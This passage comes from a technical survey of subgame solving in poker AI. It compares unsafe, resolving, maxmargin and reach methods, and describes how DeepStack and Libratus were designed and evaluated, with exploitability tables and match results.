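where n is the number of hands the opponent could hold, ε_S is the most by which the stored value of any hand falls short of what the opponent could really win with it, and ε_R is the exploitability of the solution within the gadget. Small errors in many hands can therefore add up.

In the Leduc experiment, the gadget recovered the equilibrium that unsafe solving had lost, and the error shrank toward zero as CFR ran longer. Burch and colleagues then tried a poor blueprint from an abstraction, whose exploitability was 0.382 chips per hand. Safe solving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while with unsafe solving it was 0.39. Yet in matches against the original blueprint, the unsafe version won about 0.004 chips per hand more than the safe one.

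The gadget was originally a way to save memory. A program could keep one value for each opponent hand, throw away the strategy for the subgame, and rebuild it when needed. DeepStack later used the same step at every decision.

### One gadget, many solutions

Safe solving guarantees only that the program gets no worse. Suppose player 1's blueprint in the biased matching pennies game is to choose heads half the time. It wins 1/2 on average when player 2 chose heads and 1 when player 2 chose tails, so its exploitability is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. If player 1 uses these two values as the stopping payoffs, the new strategy must win at least 1/2 against heads and at least 1 against tails. Only the blueprint does both, so solving the gadget leaves the strategy unchanged.

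The requirement for tails is stricter than necessary. The blueprint guarantees player 1 only 1/2, so a stopping payoff of 1/2 in both cases is still safe. Player 1 now needs x ≥ 1/2 and 2(1 − x) ≥ 1/2, which allows any probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4. All of these strategies have the same value in the gadget, because player 2 can always stop and hold player 1 to 1/2. In the full game, their exploitability is 1/6 at either end of the range and 0 at x = 2/3. A solver that accepts any equilibrium of the gadget need not return x = 2/3.

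### Maxmargin solving

Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, proposed choosing the solution that improves on the blueprint by as much as possible. For each opponent hand, they calculate how much less the hand can win against the new strategy than against the blueprint. The smallest of these reductions is the margin:

margin = min over h of [v(h, σ) − v(h, σ′)]

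Resolving only ensures that the margin is not negative, while maxmargin solving makes it as large as possible. In the maxmargin gadget, the opponent cannot stop but chooses which hand to start with. The gadget shifts the payoffs for each hand so that the blueprint scores zero with all of them. The opponent picks the hand where the program has improved least, so the program must raise its weakest result.

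In the matching pennies example with two payoffs of 1/2, player 1 maximizes the smaller of x − 1/2 and 2(1 − x) − 1/2, which gives the equilibrium, x = 2/3. With the original payoffs of 1/2 and 1, maxmargin solving also returns the blueprint, because every other strategy has a negative margin.

If a perfect opponent would enter the subgame, a positive margin lowers exploitability by at least the margin multiplied by the probability that the cards and the program's own actions lead there. Schmid compared the methods on about 2,000 river subgames, with a big blind of 100 chips. The blueprint came from an improved version of Nyx, the program that came second in a no-limit event at the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

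| Method | Average margin (chips) |
|---|---|
| Maxmargin | 101.5 ± 7.1 |
| Resolving | 8.8 ± 2.5 |
| Unsafe | −518.5 ± 49.2 |

After unsafe solving, the opponent could typically win about 5 big blinds more than before with at least one hand. Exploitability did not necessarily rise by that much, because a perfect opponent might rarely be able to reach the river with that hand, and other hands may have lost value.

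### Choosing among the gadget's equilibria

For some years researchers generally regarded maxmargin solving as an improvement on resolving, although DeepStack's developers had found that resolving worked better in early tests. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) showed that either method can perform better, depending on which of the gadget's equilibria the solver finds.

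One example is matching pennies with an extra option. Player 1 wins 1 for matching player 2's hidden choice and 0 for failing to match it, but can also forfeit and lose 1. Forfeiting is never sensible, but the blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses heads the other half, which earns 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails. These become the stopping payoffs, and every strategy in the table earns at least that much against each choice.

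| Player 1's strategy | Forfeit, heads, tails | Against heads | Against tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Always heads | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Maxmargin solution | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Full-game equilibrium | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The resolving gadget can therefore return anything from the blueprint to a perfect strategy. Maxmargin solving returns only the strategy in the third row. The blueprint did 1/2 worse against tails than against heads, and that gap remains because maxmargin solving raises both results by 3/4.

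Resolving can keep the blueprint because the opponent can always stop, in which case player 1 never acts in the gadget and forfeiting doesn't reduce its value there. Kubíček and colleagues remove such solutions by making the opponent continue with a very small probability, which they shrink toward zero. The solver then has to choose a sensible action in case the opponent continues. They call the result a gadget game sequential equilibrium. The probabilities can be the same for every hand or follow the opponent's range under the blueprint.

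In the example, this rules out forfeiting but does not necessarily lead to the full-game equilibrium. If the small probabilities favor heads, player 1 always chooses heads, and exploitability falls from the blueprint's 1 to 1/2. In the biased game, with stopping payoffs of 1/2, the same method usually pushes player 1 to one end of the range from 1/2 to 3/4, and neither end is less exploitable than the blueprint. Kubíček and colleagues proved that for every solution of a gadget there is a refined solution that does at least as well against every opponent hand, but the probabilities that would produce it may be unknown.

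They tested the method in three games where exact exploitability is easy to compute:

- Leduc hold'em, solved again after the public card appears
- Goofspiel with five cards each, in which players make secret bids for prizes
- Liar's dice with one four-sided die each, in which players bluff about the dice they have rolled

The experiments used 25 blueprints from different stages of CFR training and 20 random ones for each game, and solved the subgames with 5,000 passes of CFR. In the best cases, refinement cut exploitability by more than 50% compared with ordinary solutions of the same gadget. It often helped and did not make the results worse, with larger gains for resolving than for maxmargin. Without refinement, maxmargin often gave the less exploitable strategy, but with probabilities based on the blueprint's range, resolving did better in Leduc. CFR needed more passes to converge with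 refinement, but stopping it early gave results no worse than leaving refinement out.

No refinement can help if the gadget excludes every good strategy. Suppose the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors is to play rock every time. A safe strategy must still beat scissors every time, and only rock does that. Both gadgets therefore return the blueprint, which loses every round to paper.

### Why unsafe solving often works

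Ganzfried and Sandholm found that unsafe solving on the river made their no-limit program significantly stronger in matches against the best programs from the 2013 competition. Brown and Sandholm later measured exact exploitability instead, using simplified forms of no-limit hold'em that end after the flop or the turn. Their blueprints sorted hands into buckets in the last round, and the program then solved that round again without buckets. Results are in mbb/h.

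| Game and number of buckets | Blueprint | Unsafe | Resolving | Maxmargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game, 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 60.2 | 30.1 |
| Small flop game, 2,000 | 37.4 | 4.0 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Small flop game, 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Large flop game, 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 134.7 |
| Large flop game, 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 101.7 | 77.9 |
| Large flop game, 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 19.5 |
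| Turn game, 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 427.6 |
| Turn game, 2,000 | 465.1 | 86.0 | 321.5 | 299.6 |
| Turn game, 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 251.8 | 234.4 |

Unsafe solving was the best of the three methods in eight of the nine tests, removing 77% to 94% of the blueprint's exploitability. In the ninth, it made the program almost ten times as exploitable. Blueprint quality alone does not explain this failure, because unsafe solving also improved the small flop game's best blueprint, which was less exploitable than the one in the failed test. Both safe methods reduced exploitability in every test, but in the turn game they left at least two-thirds of it with the finest buckets and more than 60% with the coarsest.

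Safe methods improve play less partly because they have to protect against each opponent hand separately. Brown and Sandholm give an example in which two hands are worth 1 and 10 to the opponent. A safe method would allow a strategy that lowers these values to 0.99 and 9.99, but not one that changes them to 1.01 and 0, although the second is probably much better. Unsafe solving weights each hand by its probability under the blueprint, so it can allow a small loss against one hand for a large gain against another. When the blueprint plays the subgame badly but gives a roughly accurate range, the benefit can easily outweigh the risk.

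The danger also depends on what the opponent can still do. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent has already moved when the subgame begins, so nothing inside the subgame penalizes a player for always choosing rock. A poker opponent can still bet, call, raise or fold. Ganzfried and Sandholm proved that unsafe solving gives a strategy with low exploitability if every badly exploitable strategy would also lose to some change in the opponent's play within the subgame. They call the result "somewhat trivial", and the condition is hard to check for a large poker game. Still, it suggests that unsafe solving is more dangerous when the opponent has already made most of their important decisions.

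In the 2026 experiments, unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved. The refined resolving method, which uses the blueprint's range for its small probabilities, performed about as well as unsafe solving while keeping the safety guarantee. Kubíček and colleagues also played the methods against each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, searching only one move ahead and using a learned estimate of what followed. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and maxmargin did badly, while in liar's dice the order was reversed. Refined resolving did well in both games. They have not yet tested refined resolving in Texas hold'em.

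## DeepStack: solving again at every decision

DeepStack uses the resolving gadget at every decision. Earlier programs that solved subgames followed a stored blueprint until late in the hand, but DeepStack has no blueprint. When it has to act, it solves the game from the current situation, takes one action and discards the rest of the solution. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving.

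### What DeepStack remembers

To use the gadget, a program has to know how likely it is to hold each hand and how much the opponent may win with each of theirs. DeepStack keeps these as two lists. One is its own range, and the other contains the opponent's counterfactual values, meaning what the opponent would expect to win with each hand if they had played to reach this point. At the start of a hand, all of DeepStack's possible hands are equally likely, and its solver provides the value of being dealt each opponent hand. DeepStack then follows three rules:

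- After its own action, it updates its range by Bayes' rule, using the probability that each hand would have taken that action. It replaces the opponent's values with the ones that its solution gives after the action.
- After a public card, it removes the hands that contain that card from its range. It takes the opponent's values for that card from its last solution.
- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

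The last rule works even though a bet usually reveals something about the bettor's cards, because the stored value of each hand already assumes that the opponent will choose the best action with it. Moravčík and colleagues proved that these values can therefore serve as limits after the opponent acts. DeepStack's exploitability does not rise if its reply keeps every opponent hand at or below that hand's stored value. DeepStack needs no estimate of which hands the opponent would bet. In the gadget, the opponent can take the stored value of a hand or play on with it, so the solver computes which hands are worth playing.

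This is why DeepStack never has to translate a bet. Suppose the pot is 10 chips on the river and DeepStack checks. The tree it has just solved allows the opponent to bet 5, 10, 20 or all-in, and one of the opponent's medium-strength hands is worth 4 chips in that solution. The opponent then bets 7. An abstraction bot would have to treat this as a bet of 5 or 10. DeepStack builds a new tree in which the pot is 17 and a call costs 7, and looks for a strategy that holds the medium-strength hand to at most 4 chips and every other hand to at most its value in the earlier solution. If it finds one, the opponent has gained nothing by betting a size that the earlier tree left out.

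Such a strategy may not exist, because for some hands a bet of 7 may be better than any size in the earlier tree. In that case, the opponent gains. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, consider this the only remaining source of error from unusual bets, and a small one in practice if the tree includes a few good sizes.

### How far the search looks

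Solving to the end of the hand is feasible only in the last rounds. A no-limit hand has more than 10^160 decision points from its start. Stopping after four actions cuts this to at most 10^17, and allowing only a few bet sizes cuts it further to about 10^7. The table shows what DeepStack searches in each round. Its own next action can also always be a fold or a call, and the rest of the tree uses a similar short list of bets.

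| Round | Passes of CFR | Bets DeepStack can choose | Where the tree ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,000 | Half pot, pot, all-in | End of the round |
| Flop | 1,000 | Half pot, pot, all-in | End of the round |
| Turn | 1,000 | Half pot, pot, all-in | End of the hand, with similar hands grouped on the river |
| River | 2,000 | Half pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | End of the hand |

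In the first two rounds, DeepStack uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth at the edge of the tree. It has to run the network again on every pass of CFR, because these values depend on both players' ranges, and each pass changes how often each hand reaches the edge. A chess program, by contrast, can evaluate a position at the edge once and keep the result.

The first round is especially slow to solve because 22,100 different flops can follow it. For the first 980 passes, DeepStack uses an auxiliary network that estimates the average value over all of these flops. For the last 20, which are the only ones that count toward the final strategy, it evaluates every flop separately. It saves these solutions and reuses them when the same betting sequence recurs.

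Moravčík and colleagues chose these settings so that DeepStack would play at least as fast as a person on one ordinary graphics card, an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080. In their match against professionals, DeepStack averaged 3 seconds per action and the professionals averaged 15, although some of them were playing several games at once. DeepStack was slowest on the flop, where it took about 6 seconds per action.

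To test how much the short list of bets matters, DeepStack's developers solved 100 random river situations with different lists and compared the hand values with those from a longer calculation using nine bet sizes. With only pot-sized and all-in bets, the total error across all hands was 25.5 mbb/h. Using all nine sizes with the same number of passes reduced it to 18.1 but made the tree nine times as large. The choice of sizes mattered more than the number of sizes. Half-pot and all-in bets gave an error of 58.2, and adding the half-pot bet to the pot-sized and all-in bets raised the error from 25.5 to 41.4.

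### The value network

DeepStack has one counterfactual value network for situations just after the flop and another for situations just after the turn card. Each takes the pot size, as a fraction of the players' stacks, and the two players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand that either player could hold. DeepStack first sorts the possible hands into 1,000 buckets according to how they fit the public cards, and adds up each player's probabilities in each bucket. This gives the network 2,001 inputs, which are followed by seven hidden layers of 500 units each. The network returns a value for each player's buckets as a fraction of the pot, and DeepStack converts these into values for hands.

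An ordinary network doesn't guarantee that the two players' results add up to zero, so DeepStack corrects them. Suppose the values, weighted by the ranges, imply that one player will win 0.30 of the pot on average and the other will lose 0.26. These results add up to 0.04, so DeepStack subtracts half of that, 0.02, from every value of both players, which makes the averages 0.28 and −0.28. Training includes this step, so the network learns to produce values that are accurate after the correction.

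Moravčík and colleagues trained the turn network on 10 million random situations. For each one, they drew public cards, a pot size and two ranges, then solved the rest of the hand with 1,000 iterations of CFR+. To make a random range, they ranked the hands by strength, divided the probability at random between the weaker and stronger halves, and kept splitting each half in the same way until every hand had its own probability. This produces many ranges that no sensible player would have, but CFR passes through such ranges while it is still far from a solution.

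The flop network learned from 1 million situations. Solving these to the end would have taken too long, so the solver stopped at the turn and used the already trained turn network there. Errors in the turn network therefore carry over into the training data for the flop network.

DeepStack depends heavily on this stored knowledge. Before the first match, solving the turn situations took more than 175 core-years, and solving the flop situations took another half a year of graphics-card time. During play, DeepStack searches the bets in the current round for a few seconds and uses a fixed network to estimate everything after that. The network also influences later searches. When the turn card is dealt, the opponent's stored values come from the last flop solution, where they were averages of the turn network's estimates. DeepStack solves to the end of the hand only on the turn and river, and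 even then within limits inherited from earlier rounds.

The networks were far from exact. Moravčík and colleagues report that, on situations outside the training data, the average Huber loss was 0.026 for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network, with hand values measured as fractions of the pot. The flop network's loss on its own training data was only 0.008, which suggests it had too few examples. Huber loss is half the squared error when the error is small, so if the loss has its usual settings, 0.026 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23 of the pot for a single hand. Some of this error may be harmless, because a situation can have several equilibria with different hand values, and the network may have learned a different one from the one the solver found.

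Buckets are another source of error. In *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Hopner and Loza Mencía (2018) call them an "implicit card abstraction". They trained smaller versions of the turn network on 300,000 solved situations. With 1,000 buckets like DeepStack's, the Huber loss on new situations was 0.0297 after converting the values back to hands. A network that received the individual hands and public cards had a loss of 0.0143. DeepStack can still act differently with two hands in the same bucket, because its search tree keeps them apart, but its network gives both the same value at the tree's depth limit.

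### The theorem

Moravčík and colleagues proved that continual re-solving with a value function has an exploitability below

k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the largest error in the value function, T is the number of passes of CFR at each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The first term comes from wrong values at the edge of the search tree, and more search during play does not reduce it. The second term comes from stopping CFR early, and quadrupling the number of passes halves it. Guaranteeing zero exploitability would take a perfect value function and unlimited passes.

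The proof gives a fuller version of the bound, which shows that errors build up over a hand. After d re-solves it is

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε

where ε is now the total error over the opponent's hands and j and k are again constants. After one re-solve, the bound contains 2k/√T and 3jε. After four, it contains 5k/√T and 9jε. Each solution sets the limits for the next, so a mistake in one can pass into all the later ones.

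The bound is useful for showing what exploitability depends on, but it is much too loose to give an estimate for no-limit hold'em. One part of k is the range of possible payoffs multiplied by the number of information sets in the tree and the square root of the number of actions. Payoffs run from −200 to 200 big blinds. Even a tree that contained only DeepStack's first decision would have 1,326 information sets and five actions, and after 1,000 passes this part of the bound would be

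400 × 1,326 × √5 / √1,000 ≈ 37,500 big blinds per hand

No player can lose more than 200. CFR usually converges far faster than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't say how much faster.

DeepStack also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its solver considers only a few bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues write that this "voids the soundness property", and that they accepted it in order to play at human speed. The solver finds a good strategy for a game in which both players are limited to those sizes, and the theorem doesn't cover opponents who use others. The training data is similarly limited, because the solved turn situations included only pot-sized and all-in bets.

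DeepStack also departs from the theorem in the values it stores for the opponent. The theorem assumes these are what a perfect opponent would win against DeepStack's last solution, but DeepStack stores what the simulated opponent won in the solver's self-play, which is slightly less. Moravčík and colleagues had no proof that this is sound, but in preliminary tests on smaller games it generally made strategies less exploitable. They suggest that two errors partly cancel. Each inexact solution loses a little to a perfect opponent, which would gradually raise the limits, while the self-play values are slightly too low.

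DeepStack also gives up part of the gadget's protection to save time when it acts first in a round. It uses the opponent's range from its previous solution and, with 90% probability, makes the simulated opponent continue with a hand from that range. This speeds up the solver but removes the safety guarantee if the range is wrong. When DeepStack acts second, it mixes the estimated range with a uniform one and always lets the opponent stop, which keeps the guarantee. Its play is therefore partly unsafe in the sense of the previous section, and its exploitability in practice has to be measured by experiment.

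### The match against professionals

In November and December 2016, 33 professional players from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit them. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and the best three won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

DeepStack won by 492 ± 220 mbb/h, nearly ten times the margin that professionals consider sizable. After AIVAT's correction for luck, the estimate is 486 ± 40 mbb/h (both ranges are 95% confidence intervals). DeepStack's own value networks supplied AIVAT's value estimates, which does not bias the result. The correction reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which made even a 3,000-hand match informative. The top-ranked player beat DeepStack by 515 mbb/h before the correction, but the corrected estimate put DeepStack ahead by 70 ± 119 mbb/h.

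Eleven players finished their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. DeepStack beat them by an average of 394 mbb/h, and its lead was statistically significant against all but the player in first place.

These results show that DeepStack plays well, but some of its opponents played badly. Two of the eleven lost about 1,000 mbb/h, with margins of error below 200, so they would have lost less by folding every hand. Zarick and colleagues studied the published hands and found that many of the human players acted far from sound strategy by the standards of both programs and professionals. They therefore could not use most of the situations in those hands to check their own copy of DeepStack, and compared only how it played the first action of a hand. Beating these players is weak evidence of low exploitability, especially as none of them had access to DeepStack's strategy and 3,000 hands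 gave them little time to find a flaw.

### Local best response

Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against LBR, the opponent that has access to a program's strategy and looks one action ahead. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h, so a negative number means LBR lost. In the last three settings, LBR only checks or calls in the rounds before the ones listed.

| LBR's actions | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards | Always folds | DeepStack |
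|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call in every round | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 | −424 ± 37 | 250 | −428 ± 87 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in on the turn and river | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 | −536 ± 87 | 750 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bets on the turn; fold, call on the river | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 | 2,403 ± 87 | 750 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets on the flop; fold, call afterwards | 983 ± 95 | 1,227 ± 79 | 847 ± 78 | 1,008 ± 68 | 750 | −602 ± 214 |

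(For the third setting, Lisý and Bowling report the same figures for the other bots but describe LBR as choosing among 56 bets on the river too. Full Cards has stacks of 100 big blinds, and the others have 200.)

DeepStack beat LBR in all four settings, while the three competition bots lost in every one. The comparison with Full Cards is more informative because that program also distinguishes every hand but plays from a stored table. The two programs did about equally well in the first two settings, where LBR used only actions that Full Cards had stored. In the third setting, LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes, most of which Full Cards had to translate. Full Cards lost 2,403 mbb/h there, while DeepStack won 775. This is fairly strong evidence that re-solving from the actual bet removes the weakness that translation creates.

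The fourth setting targets the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its value network, and LBR lost there as well. A further test by Moravčík and colleagues showed that DeepStack did not need many bet sizes of its own to avoid losing to LBR. LBR lost by 479 ± 216 when DeepStack could choose only pot-sized and all-in bets for its next action, and by 406 ± 218 when it had five sizes.

None of this puts an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, because LBR can lose to a program that is still exploitable, as it does to Full Cards. Moravčík and colleagues say their result does not prove DeepStack flawless, but conclude that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search than finding those of the abstraction bots.

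A program can also beat LBR without searching. *OpenHoldem* includes a network trained by reinforcement learning that picks each action in about 4 milliseconds, and LBR lost to it by 336 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. *OpenHoldem* attributes this result to the network's low exploitability, but the result does not establish that the network's exploitability is low. If a program that searches and a network that does not both beat LBR, the test does not show which is less exploitable.

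### Copies of DeepStack

DeepStack's developers released code for Leduc hold'em but not for the no-limit program, so other researchers had to build their own versions. Zarick and colleagues built one that beat LBR by 536 ± 68 mbb/h when LBR could only fold or call, a result similar to the original's. It lost to Slumbot by 63 ± 40 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. The margins are one standard error, so the loss to Slumbot is compatible with a draw.

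They then built an improved program, Supremus. Its networks learned from 5 million flop situations, 20 million turn situations and 50 million river situations. DeepStack had no river network. Supremus also uses a faster variant of CFR and considers more bet sizes. Its more efficient GPU code completes 1,000 passes on the flop in 0.8 seconds, six times as fast as DeepStack. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44 mbb/h, which is 239 mbb/h better than the copy of DeepStack did. Because both the networks and the search changed, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

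Supremus also beat LBR by 951 ± 96 mbb/h. This does not establish Zarick and colleagues' claim that Supremus is less exploitable than DeepStack, because LBR's lower bound on exploitability is zero for both programs, and LBR may have lost by more only because its assumptions fit Supremus worse. They also mention "an exploitability of 3 mbb/g" when comparing how quickly the solvers converge, but that figure seems to apply to the small game at a single decision, not to Supremus's play as a whole.

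*OpenHoldem* describes another copy of DeepStack, which beat Slumbot by 103 mbb/h over 100,000 hands. One experiment kept the networks the same and changed only the number of CFR passes at each decision. The program lost to Slumbot by 224 mbb/h with 500 passes and won by 93 with 1,000. That difference of 317 mbb/h is large, and the experiment isolates the effect of search better than the comparison with Supremus does. It also shows that a program that searches too briefly can be weaker than a good stored strategy. But these are match results, and the paper does not measure how the extra passes changed exploitability.

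### Tests that nobody has reported

ABR and CDBR are stronger opponents than LBR, but neither *Approximate Exploitability* nor the paper by Milec and colleagues reports testing them against DeepStack or a copy of it. *OpenHoldem* has its own learned best response and its own version of DeepStack, but gives no result for one against the other. The best published lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability therefore still appears to be zero.

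Time is one likely obstacle. DeepStack spent about 7 seconds computing per hand in the match, so a learner that needed 10 million hands of practice would take one graphics card more than two years to train. CDBR avoids that training, and a team with a copy of DeepStack already has the kind of value function CDBR uses. But CDBR would still have to run DeepStack's solver at each of DeepStack's decisions in its search tree.

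*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) argues that exploitability, as defined for a fixed strategy, is a poor measure of the worst case for a program that computes its strategy during play. It proposes ε-soundness instead, which compares the program's worst-case results over repeated games with those of an approximate equilibrium. The two measures should largely agree for DeepStack, because its strategy is static.

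## Libratus: a blueprint refined during play

Unlike DeepStack, Libratus stores a blueprint, which is a strategy table for an abstraction of the whole game. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University developed it at about the same time as DeepStack, and in January 2017 it beat four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em. It uses no neural network. From the turn onward it searches to the end of the hand, so it doesn't need a network to estimate values at the edge of the search tree. Its developers could play the same table with and without search, so the difference between the two results comes from the search.

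### The three parts

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus as a blueprint, a subgame solver and a module that extends the blueprint overnight.

The blueprint keeps every hand separate in the first two rounds. It sorts the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million buckets, and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million, or about 1,900 hands per bucket. Most of its bet sizes are simple fractions or multiples of the pot, based on the bets that earlier competition programs made most often. Brown and Sandholm solved this abstraction with a version of CFR that samples hands, which they made about three times faster by usually skipping actions whose regret was already very negative.

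Libratus normally follows the blueprint before the flop and on the flop. If the opponent bets a size that the blueprint lacks in those rounds, Libratus translates it to a nearby stored size, as the abstraction bots do, but with more sizes to choose from. On the turn, it builds a new game without card buckets from the current situation and solves it to the end of the hand. It solves again after each later opponent bet. On the turn and river, the blueprint only provides estimates of what each opponent hand is worth, and safe solving uses these estimates as limits.

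However, the first search in a hand is usually unsafe. Brown and Sandholm used unsafe solving when play reaches the turn because it often works well and needs less stored information. All later searches in the hand are safe. At the first search, Libratus also raises or lowers all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%, so that opponents must keep adapting.

The overnight module repaired gaps that the human players had found. Each day it picked three first-round bet sizes, based on how often the players had used them and how far they were from the nearest stored size. Three was about as many as the available computers could handle in 24 hours. The module calculated a strategy for play after each bet, and Libratus added the new strategies to the blueprint if they had converged well enough by morning. The module computed approximate equilibrium strategies, which should help against anyone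 who makes the same bets, and for the most part did not try to exploit the players' mistakes.

### Credit for the opponent's mistakes

Resolving and maxmargin solving limit what the opponent can expect to win with every hand, even hands the opponent should not have at that point. For example, a program using either method still defends on later rounds against a seven and a two of different suits, which is widely considered the worst starting hand and which a sensible player folds immediately. Brown and Sandholm introduced reach subgame solving, which relaxes the limit for such hands because the opponent has already lost something by playing them.

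The coin game shows how this works. Selling is again worth $0.50 to the owner after heads and −$0.50 after tails. Suppose the guesser can also forfeit when the owner keeps the coin, and that forfeiting pays the owner $1, the same as a wrong guess. The guesser's blueprint is to say heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time, and forfeit otherwise. Keeping the coin is then worth $0 to the owner after heads and $0.50 after tails.

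An owner who keeps the coin after heads gives up the $0.50 they would get by selling it. Brown and Sandholm call this loss a gift. Keeping the coin after heads can become worth $0.50 more before the owner has any reason to keep it, so reach solving raises the limit for heads from $0 to $0.50. The limit for tails stays at $0.50 because keeping the coin is already the owner's best choice after tails. The guesser can now say heads less often, which reduces the owner's winnings after tails.

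| Guesser's strategy | Says heads | Value of keeping heads | Value of keeping tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe | always | −$1 | $1 | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | −$0.25 | $0.25 | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with reach | 1/2 | $0 | $0 | $0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |

Maxmargin with reach still falls short of equilibrium because its objective is to improve on both limits equally. Lowering the value of heads further below $0.50 does not help the guesser, since the owner would sell after heads anyway.

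A gift has to cover every subgame that can follow the mistake. Suppose that after the owner keeps the coin, a public coin flip decides which of two identical guessing games they play. If the guesser changes strategy in only one game, the value of heads there can rise by $1, because the players reach it half the time and the average rises by only $0.50. But if the guesser does this in both games, keeping the coin after heads becomes worth $1, and the owner will no longer sell. Limiting the rise to $0.50 in each game avoids this.

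Search elsewhere can also eliminate a gift by lowering the value of the action the opponent should have taken. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm therefore counted only gifts from actions that end the hand immediately, such as folding, because search can't change their values. They proved that, with these precautions, reach-maxmargin solving has an exploitability bound at least as good as that of ordinary maxmargin.

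### Estimates instead of strict limits

Both older safe methods base their limits on what a perfect opponent could win against the blueprint. If the blueprint's buckets are coarse, that opponent can win a lot, and the limits are too loose to force much improvement. Brown and Sandholm replaced these limits with estimates of what each hand would be worth if both players played well.

An abstraction can give good estimates even when its strategy is poor. In a reduced form of hold'em, an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game gave an estimate of 35 mbb/h for the value of the better seat, close to the true value of 37. But a perfect opponent could beat its strategy for the other seat by 112 mbb/h.

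Suppose σ* is the least exploitable strategy that the program could get by changing only its play in the subgames. If every estimate is within Δ of what the hand is really worth against σ*, maxmargin solving with these estimates guarantees that

exploitability ≤ exploitability of σ* + 2Δ

Unlike the guarantee for ordinary safe solving, this one is not relative to the blueprint, so search can make the program more exploitable than the blueprint if the estimates are bad enough. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* still describes solving with estimates as "safe", but in a weaker sense than the word has for resolving.

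Brown and Sandholm also allowed for errors in the estimates. In their distributional method, the payoff for stopping is drawn at random from a bell curve centered on the estimate, and the simulated opponent sees the exact payoff before deciding whether to continue. A narrow curve gives ordinary resolving. With a wide one, the solver maximizes the total improvement across all the opponent's hands, so it can accept a worse result against one hand to get a better one against another, as unsafe solving does.

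### Exact exploitability with and without search

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in the two flop games and one turn game they had used to compare unsafe solving, resolving and maxmargin. The flop games differ in how many actions they allow. As before, search replaces the blueprint's bucketed strategy for the last round. Both players have the same short list of bets, so neither faces an unfamiliar bet.

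The tables give exploitability in mbb/h, with the number of buckets at the top of each column. The rows with estimates use resolving. "Undivided gifts" means that the program scales up the gifts as if each could go entirely to one set of public cards, which weakens the guarantee.

| Flop games | Small, 200 | Small, 2,000 | Small, 30,000 | Large, 200 | Large, 2,000 | Large, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
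| Blueprint alone | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.13 | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe | 14.7 | 3.96 | 0.55 | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 60.2 | 17.8 | 5.41 | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 30.1 | 14.0 | 4.34 | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Maxmargin, reach | 29.9 | 13.9 | 4.15 | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Maxmargin, reach, undivided gifts | 24.9 | 9.81 | 2.59 | 130.3 | 66.8 | 16.4 |
| Estimates | 11.7 | 6.26 | 2.42 | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
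| Estimates, distributional | 10.4 | 6.25 | 3.43 | 49.6 | 39.0 | 10.5 |
| Estimates, distributional, reach | 10.2 | 5.80 | 2.26 | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.84 |
| Estimates, distributional, reach, undivided gifts | 9.56 | 4.92 | 1.73 | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.78 |

| Turn game | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 130.4 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 454.9 | 321.5 | 251.8 |
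| Maxmargin | 427.6 | 299.6 | 234.4 |
| Maxmargin, reach | 424.4 | 298.3 | 233.5 |
| Maxmargin, reach, undivided gifts | 333.4 | 229.4 | 175.5 |
| Estimates | 120.6 | 89.4 | 76.4 |
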